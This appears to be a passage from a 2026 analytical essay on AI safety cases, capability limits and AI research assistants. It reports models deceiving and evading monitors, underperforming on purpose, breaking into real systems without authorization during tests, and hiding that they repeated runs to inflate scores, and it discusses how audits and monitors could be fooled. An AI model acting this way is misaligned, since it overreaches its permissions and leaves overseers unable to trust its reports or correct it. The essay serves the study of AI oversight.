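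This avoids a weakness of danger tests, which can only look for abilities that someone has thought of. A developer can also measure perplexity before building a scaffold or training the model for any job. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

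### What a limit on prediction leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as assistants. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

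His comparison of OpenAI's models shows the gap clearly. The table gives the figures as reported in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

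A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

The same happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, he attributes nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* likewise credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in reasoning and software work, which are the skills that turned chatbots into research assistants.

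The limit doesn't cover scaffolding. Developers measure perplexity on the base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, so a notes file, a search tool, 64 subagents or two days of running time can't change the score. In the earlier sum, the limit restricts part of c but not g. A research team could make every improvement to its assistant that weakens an inability argument without getting any closer to the limit.

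A limit on perplexity would still have some effect, especially now. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The measurements use a small amount of code from OpenAI's systems, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact. If the acceleration is real, a limit that would have allowed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025 would block much of the progress of 2026.

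Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It compares the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with the reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this might be worthwhile. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or to labs that respond to a cap by putting all their effort into the remaining ways to improve.

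Kaplan also worries about that last possibility. According to Lorica, he expects that a limit on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. 极客慢生活 cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Such a limit could therefore slow capability growth while giving developers less reason to trust the assistants they build.

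Labs might also manipulate the measure by making a model seem worse at prediction than it is, which would keep it within the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, however capable it was. Even honest labs would need to adjust their figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them seem closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment isn't hard.

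*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) helps to explain why pretraining seems a convenient place to set a limit. Pretraining needs huge amounts of hardware and energy, which governments can track, and its results are roughly predictable. Both advantages shrink as more progress comes from sources other than pretraining. Pachocki did call for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan also wants other measurements, including how capable a model is after all its training. For research assistants, a useful limit would have to cover the complete system, which again raises the difficulties of full-strength testing.

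### Slower research and harder questions

Relying on weaker assistants also slows safety research. They need more supervision, fail more often on long projects, and leave more of the work to scarce human researchers. The amount of safety work lost depends on how much stronger assistants could contribute, but the loss is probably greatest on the hardest questions.

*LLMs for Alignment Research* describes the problem from the experience of a user working on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, mostly with versions of Claude older than Claude 3. The models were useful for programming, since their code would eventually work if the user kept pointing out mistakes. On safety questions, they agreed with everything, repeated the user's points back and reasoned badly when they tried to add something. These were impressions of models now long out of date. The contrast between programming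 and safety research may still hold in part, because weak models can correct code when it fails to run but get no similar signal when an argument is bad.

The essay replies that developers should make models more useful for safety research in particular. It suggests pairing safety researchers with engineers to build tools for them. A researcher might highlight a faulty passage in a model's answer, choose or write a correction, and preview how the model would behave after learning from it, including any unwanted effects. The essay also suggests fine-tuning models on safety work and connecting them to proof-checking software. A commenter on the essay mentions a chatbot that searches a library of AI safety articles before it answers.

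Much of this fits an inability argument. A library of safety articles won't help anyone make a virus, and a better way to give feedback mainly saves the researcher's time. The essay also favors models that collaborate over ones that take a request and work alone, which reduces demand for the long unattended runs that raise several dangers at once. The underlying model could still do such runs if somebody set them up, so a collaborative design doesn't by itself show that a model is weak.

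Outside the essay's specialty, safety research is also harder to distinguish from other AI research. Another commenter points out that many safety researchers do a lot of ordinary machine learning and mathematics, which are just as useful for building more capable models.

### Competitors and the end of a delay

A company that limits its models alone may fall behind its competitors. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If so, a careful company's delay gives it more time to prepare but doesn't stop others from building models with dangerous abilities.

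Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. An agreed limit would put careful companies at less of a competitive disadvantage, but only if each company could check that the others were complying.

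Even a well-enforced limit on models leaves researchers free to discover better ways of training them. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that this progress would build up during a pause, and that the pause would probably end suddenly if China stole the results. The industry would then have untapped ability that nobody had measured, and the first model after the pause might be much more capable than the previous one. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power. If such a limit covered experiments and running models as well as training, it would also restrain long runs and large teams of copies, which a limit on perplexity does not restrict.

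The plan is to delay until developers can show that the next step is safe. Stein-Perlman's last objection is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers will either have to keep the limit for much longer than its supporters expect or lift it on weak evidence.

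## Fourth view: use stronger assistants and justify their safety in other ways

On the fourth view, developers should give up an inability argument if it prevents them from using a much better research assistant, because stronger AI systems might help produce evidence sooner that the next model is safe. Developers should use the better assistant and justify its safety in other ways, such as restricting what it can access, monitoring it, and gathering evidence about how it behaves.

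Supporters can point out that the argument would not have lasted anyway, since even Clymer and colleagues expected it to scale poorly. A developer that keeps its assistants weak to preserve the argument gets less safety research done now and still has to replace the argument later. It also gets less practice at building a replacement, because it learns little about monitoring dangerous models from monitoring one that can do little harm.

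### The case for expert-level assistants

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up work on making AI more capable and another in which it speeds up work on making AI safe. Carlsmith fears disaster if the first loop takes off while the second still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce. He wants developers to aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

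Carlsmith would aim for a safe expert-level AI researcher first because he thinks this is at least as promising as leaving the work to people. If people could work out by themselves how to build a safe superintelligence, they could also build the researcher, which is no harder, and it would help them finish sooner. If they could not manage superintelligence alone, they might still manage the researcher, and it might find what they had missed. He allows that both routes might fail, but thinks automated research could still produce evidence of the danger and so help persuade people to stop.

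Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do expert alignment research. But an assistant might become an expert researcher while it was still unable to take control, and an inability argument could justify its safety for as long as that lasted. Carlsmith's plan doesn't depend on such a period, because none of the three ways he sees to deal with scheming requires a weak model. Scheming may not arise in the models developers want to use, developers may detect or prevent it, or they may get good research even out of models that scheme. He finds the last of these "quite scary", because people would have to judge the research almost entirely on its merits.

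Another argument is based on competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer promises to meet a fixed safety standard regardless of what rivals do. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, which also runs counter to the third view's hope that restraint by some developers will lead to restraint by all.

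### Catching misalignment and fixing it

Sam Bowman's 2025 essay, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, is a plan for making such assistants trustworthy without first understanding alignment in depth. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman has in mind systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. He doubts that researchers will learn in time to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will work, so he proposes to check afterwards and try again:

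1. Fine-tune the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. Audit it several times during training, using many methods at once, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behavior.
3. If an audit turns up a warning sign, look for the cause in the training data, the rewards or the training records.
4. Go back to a version from before the problem, change the training, and repeat.
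5. When the audits find nothing more, start using the model, but keep monitoring it and return to step 3 if something goes wrong.

Anthropic did a modest version of this with Claude 3.7. It tested the model during training, found it cheating on programming tasks, and partly solved the problem by changing the fine-tuning.

Bowman accepts that his plan largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. He expects about half a dozen good checks to be enough, because no model at this level could get past all of them. To do so, a model would have to keep its intention out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal activity, tell real opportunities from the many fake ones that testers set up, and manage all this with little more silent reasoning than models of 2025 were capable of.

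This is still an inability claim, though a narrower one than Clymer and colleagues described. The claim is that the model may be able to do great harm but can't hide an intention to do so from every check. Bowman expects even this claim to fail for systems that far surpass people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might get around the checks in ways no human tester had imagined.

Trying again is itself risky, because each attempt could produce a misaligned model that passes the checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checks catch 99% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If 20% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, about one in 400 of the models that pass is misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, about half of the models that pass are misaligned. The developer doesn't know which situation it is in, but the number of attempts it needs is a clue. In the first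 case, a model would usually pass on the first or second try, while in the second it would take about 50 tries on average.

The real danger may be greater, because a developer that keeps changing its training until the warnings stop may be teaching the model to avoid the checks. Bowman thinks a developer with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without seriously weakening them. With only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of repeats could be enough to seriously weaken them.

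### Anthropic's sabotage case in 2026

Anthropic has moved toward the fourth view in stages. Its older policy required a detailed case against sabotage only after a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but it found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence and published the case against sabotage anyway.

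Anthropic's first Risk Report, published later that month, used two hypothetical situations to explain how usefulness affects the risk. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work, and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, serious sabotage would be very unlikely. If models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, much as senior employees do, serious sabotage would be highly plausible, and its likelihood would depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Each improvement that lets a research assistant work longer without help moves its developer from the first situation toward the second.

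Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but not fully reliably. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" and made four claims about the model. Two concerned weakness, namely that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the tests of its own alignment, and that it had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to complete long software tasks. The other two rested on experience with earlier models and on tests that had found no dangerous, consistent goals.

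Under the July version of the policy, the safety case relies mainly on the model's weakness only at first. Anthropic suggests that later cases may draw on code review, restricted access, and tests of whether models can commit irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed, as well as on monitoring and evidence about behavior. Later cases can therefore still rely partly on inability, but the model only has to be bad at doing lasting damage unnoticed, not at long or difficult work. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and expects to meet the recommendation itself, but cannot guarantee that it will.

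In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August Risk Report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialized Model 2 for internal work, or may consider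 it too dangerous to release or too helpful to competitors.

If the first explanation is right, Model 2 is a full research assistant, strongest where the company's own researchers want help. Keeping it inside the company reduces the danger from malicious customers but does much less to prevent sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic considers sabotage most likely, for now, in models that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such models may have a chance to tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

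### The inability claim inside the new case

For August, Anthropic wrote the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product:

risk = P(the misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Misalignment here means processing inside a model that could affect what the model does and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic adds up the risk from the three kinds in the table, which lists its main claims about each.

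| Kind of misalignment | Why the risk is low before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

None of these cells contains the claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Only a narrower version appears, in the opening claim that models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses that term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to test and restrain models. The evidence comes from tests in which models were poor at reasoning silently, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively.

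Most of the table depends on this claim. Anthropic's experience that earlier models were not severely misaligned is weak evidence if those models could have hidden their misalignment. The company also can't count on monitoring to stop a model that knows how to evade monitors. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The layers of evidence are therefore less independent than they look. Six independent checks that each missed half of all misaligned models would together miss one in 64, but a model that could disguise its reasoning might get past several of them at once.

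The narrower claim leaves much more room for improving a research assistant. In February Anthropic still counted limited ability in long software tasks as reassuring, so a scaffold that helped with such tasks would have weakened the case. Under the August claim, better planning or deeper knowledge of machine learning weakens the case only if it also helps the model hide. Letting a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out would weaken the claim, even if it made the model a much better researcher.

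In the earlier margin condition, c, u, g and T now all refer to the ability to evade oversight. That makes u, the ability that testers missed, the hardest to estimate, since a model skilled at hiding might also hide that skill. Anthropic also worries that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz shares these doubts but thinks the claim is probably true for now. He expects it to become less true over time.

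The same claim supports decisions about individual models. In July, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the covert capabilities it observed gave no new reason to doubt the assessment.

OpenAI arrived at a similar mix of arguments in a different way. GPT-6 Astra received the top rating for cyberattack risk, so OpenAI could not argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous in that area, even for work inside the company. It could still make that argument about automated AI research. A researcher who uses Astra inside OpenAI therefore relies on safeguards against cyberattacks and on the model being too weak to automate AI research dangerously.

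### Incidents that nobody noticed

A case that relies on monitoring needs evidence that monitoring works, and some of the evidence from the summer of 2026 is unfavorable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization. The models were taking hacking tests with their cyber safeguards deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorized actions there.

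Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic's August case assumes that a model attempting serious harm would probably try more than once, and that the company would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz objects that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He sees little reason to trust that a company that could miss real break-ins during its own tests would notice something subtler.

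In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. Each incident involved a single copy, which didn't try to work with others, and in some cases the model tried to stop the task. The company thinks incidents like these are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and the usual safeguards are on. The reported behavior is fairly good evidence against a hidden plan, but it is poor evidence that the models were unable to hide their actions, since they didn't try and had no need to while nobody was looking.

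The incidents therefore count more against Anthropic's monitoring than against its claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic says it has since improved its containment and monitoring, and it planned an independent review with METR.

Outsiders also find a mixed case harder to check than a list of failed tests, because they have to judge the company's monitoring, training methods and experience with earlier models, most of which they can't see. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR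 received extra non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research.

### Errors that reviewers can't see

Bowkis and colleagues worry about honest mistakes in work that is hard to check. This worry becomes more serious as assistants improve, because people make fewer of the judgments themselves. A strong assistant can produce a whole safety case, with errors that fewer people are qualified to find.

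Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and responds by dividing research into three kinds. The first aims to improve a clear metric. The second is ordinary science, in which people can test a prediction or check a proof. The third is conceptual, like philosophy or forecasting, where people can only think hard about the answer and have a poor record of reaching agreement. He is optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that resemble ordinary science. Developers could then use those automated researchers to work on better ways of judging the conceptual parts.

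Developers could improve two kinds of checking. The first is checking the research itself, perhaps with other AI systems helping the human reviewer. Carlsmith isn't sure how far such help can go, and doubts that it would enable average online workers to evaluate new work in string theory. The second is checking the AI that did the research. Developers can study how it behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, then try to predict how it will behave where they can't.

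This order of work would suit the experiments that Chen and colleagues ran with Opus 4.8, in which each method received a score. It helps less with judging how far a laboratory result will carry over to a stronger system. A reviewer can repeat the experiment, but the safety of the next model depends on that judgment, which is partly conceptual.

The fourth view also changes the starting point of the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which developers use each AI system to justify trusting the next. A developer has to rely on something like Bowman's audits, which work only on models that can't hide from them, instead of arguing that the first system is too weak to scheme. The chain still begins with a claim about what the first system can't do, but a system that can't hide from an audit may be a far better researcher than one too weak to scheme. Carlsmith agrees that the possibility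 of scheming calls for stricter checks. A scheming model might plant errors that look like honest mistakes, or hold back good ideas, which no review of its finished work would reveal.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), Apollo Research, an organization that studies scheming, raises the related problem that companies may delegate work to AI faster than people can review it. AI's lower cost encourages this. The $150 that Chen and colleagues paid for an hour of a human researcher's ideas could have paid for 37 copies of Opus 4.8 running for an hour.

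Carlsmith distinguishes expert-level assistance from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. He suggests that research could continue automatically while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. People then wouldn't slow the work, but they would protect against bad research only if they caught it before other work depended on it. Deciding how large a role to give them would still involve a trade-off between safety and competitiveness.

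Anthropic expects that once models can automate AI research, they may also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. Its policy recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

Checking evidence that thoroughly takes time, and neither Carlsmith nor Bowman thinks stronger assistants remove the need for that time. Carlsmith still considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important. Bowman says a single warning sign might force a developer to throw away much of an expensive training run and start again, which is possible only if competitors and regulators leave the developer enough time.

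## What stronger assistants have added to safety research and to danger

Supporters of the fourth view accept a more dangerous assistant because they expect more safety research from it. Supporters of the third think the extra research doesn't yet justify the danger. Who is right depends on how much the research improves as assistants get stronger, and on whether the assistants also become more dangerous. Several teams measured either the improvement or the danger in the second half of 2026.

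### Repairing faults that a benchmark can measure

Research assistants look best in the experiment that set up Opus 4.8 as a safety researcher. Chen and colleagues picked ten faults that already had good tests, including lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, obeying instructions hidden in a document, grabbing power for no good reason, leaking personal information and answering confidently without knowing. For each fault, the assistants had to find a way to train a small open-weight model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to misbehave less.

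Four "librarian" agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Each of the five copies of Opus 4.8 then worked through a loop:

1. It read the survey, the leaderboard and its own notes, searched the web, and chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't change the explanation afterwards.
3. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checked that the paper matched the code.
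4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other copies to see.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% honest answers to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

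For each of the ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the assistants had never seen or heard of. The methods the team chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who each had up to eight hours. These people had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the assistants found something better than the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

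That comparison favors the assistants, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the assistants kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably did well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero, so the assistants needed only a low score to win. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

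The experiment is better evidence that trial and error has become cheap. The model fees for running five copies for the full 48 hours would have paid for less than six and a half hours of a human researcher's time. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the assistants chose their own direction. On this kind of problem, people may contribute most by deciding what to measure.

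However, the assistants can only repair faults that someone has already measured, which excludes any that are new or too rare in weak models for anyone to have written a test. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to show up only in work lasting days, so each attempt to repair them would take days instead of half an hour. They did not check whether the repairs survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models often go through.

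### Choosing experiments

An assistant can make 150 attempts when each experiment takes half an hour, but it has to choose its experiments well when each one needs a lot of computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, including selecting data for pretraining, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so the tested model gained nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end graphics processor.

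The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same coding agent and the same budget. The experts could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline, and the main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

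An assistant that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used, had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the expert baseline. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

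Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their final results has grown much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only models' final scores, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The models also rely on a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, as often happens in real research, and the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The human experts could see their scores, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions. With only four tasks, the drop could also be chance. Some of the models' research habits were poor too. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than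 that.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Most people, like most of the better model runs, combined existing methods.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people and models working together, which is closer to how a research team uses an assistant. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study was a pilot with a single task, chosen partly to try out the method.

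Very little of this is specific to safety. A skill that lets a safety team do with one hour of computing what used to take 2.3 hours does the same for a team building a more powerful model. *TasteVal* therefore measures both the benefit to safety research and the danger from automated AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the skill grows as fast in large industrial projects as it does on one processor.

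### Judging proposals and inventing methods

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can help safety teams decide which projects are worth starting. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety projects, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was highly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

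Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, agreed with the choice 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and every other model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. These included Opus 4.8, which had found better training methods than the human researchers proposed, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

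The true gap between people and models could be a good deal smaller or larger, because with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The benchmark also keeps the pairs on which people are most likely to agree. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and without the filter for confidence. The answer counted as right is an expert's opinion, since nobody has carried out the projects to see which ones worked.

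Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Leaving out the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

A harder test is to ask for a new idea that works. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research organization Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method where a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

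Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but its method slowed training considerably. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown, and even that gain seems to have come from older methods the model had already learned.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Two thirds of the cheating Chen and colleagues found was of the same kind. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark and fixed scoring limited the damage, and only one of the 39 cases reached the top three of a leaderboard. At Epoch AI, people had to check each result by hand, which uses up some of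 the time an assistant is supposed to save.

Two newer models probably knew the human paper from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up. Neither matched the original, so these models have trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

One invention is a small sample, and Epoch AI compared the models with a method that worked well enough to publish. Many human attempts at a new method would fall short of that too. The study is good evidence that these models can't reliably replace a strong research team, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an ordinary researcher who has the same budget and a few weeks.

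### Hacking and hiding

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyberattack risk, its second-highest level, and rated that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical". OpenAI says the "Critical" rating means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similarly abrupt change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the hardest so far has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

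Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 in model fees on the test, while its successor took 15.4 hours and $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right condition for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

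In tests by the security company Irregular, average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, but success at evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attack on fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's own tests produced a working attack on the official release of a widely used browser, so Irregular and OpenAI probably mean different things by "hardened".

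For a developer who follows the fourth view, Astra's greater ability to hide what it is doing is the more worrying change. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Anthropic's case for its own models depends on their lacking this kind of ability.

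OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehavior about half as often. Training probably made the model more careful, but the count alone can't rule out that it merely became better at keeping things out of its reasoning, which might also reduce flags.

### Why the ratings don't show which ability grew faster

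OpenAI gave Astra the top rating for cyberattacks but judged it to be below the danger threshold for automated AI research. Each rating shows only which side of a threshold the model is on, so the two ratings don't establish that models have improved faster at hacking than at research.

In an invented example, a new model's hacking score rises from 9.8 to 10.1, crossing the threshold of 10, while its AI research score rises from 4 to 7, short of the threshold of 8. Only the hacking rating changes, although the research score rose ten times as much. Even that comparison assumes that a point means the same on both tests, and there is no common scale for comparing, say, a break-in on a simulated network with a 15% share of another method's gain.

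A pass-or-fail test hides the size of an improvement in the same way. Sol never got into the institute's hardest network and Astra always did, but the results would look the same whether Astra was barely good enough or far better than necessary. The times are more informative because they show that GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra.

How fast assistants appear to improve can depend more on the measure chosen than on the ability being measured. From the same set of runs, Jaffe and Sherburn got a doubling time of 3 months for computing time saved and 14.6 months for final scores. Someone could quote the first figure to show that research skill was keeping up with hacking, or the second to show that it was falling behind.

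OpenAI also gave Astra far less time and computing power in its research tests than in its hacking tests, which may explain some of the gap between the two ratings.

### What the evidence does for the four views

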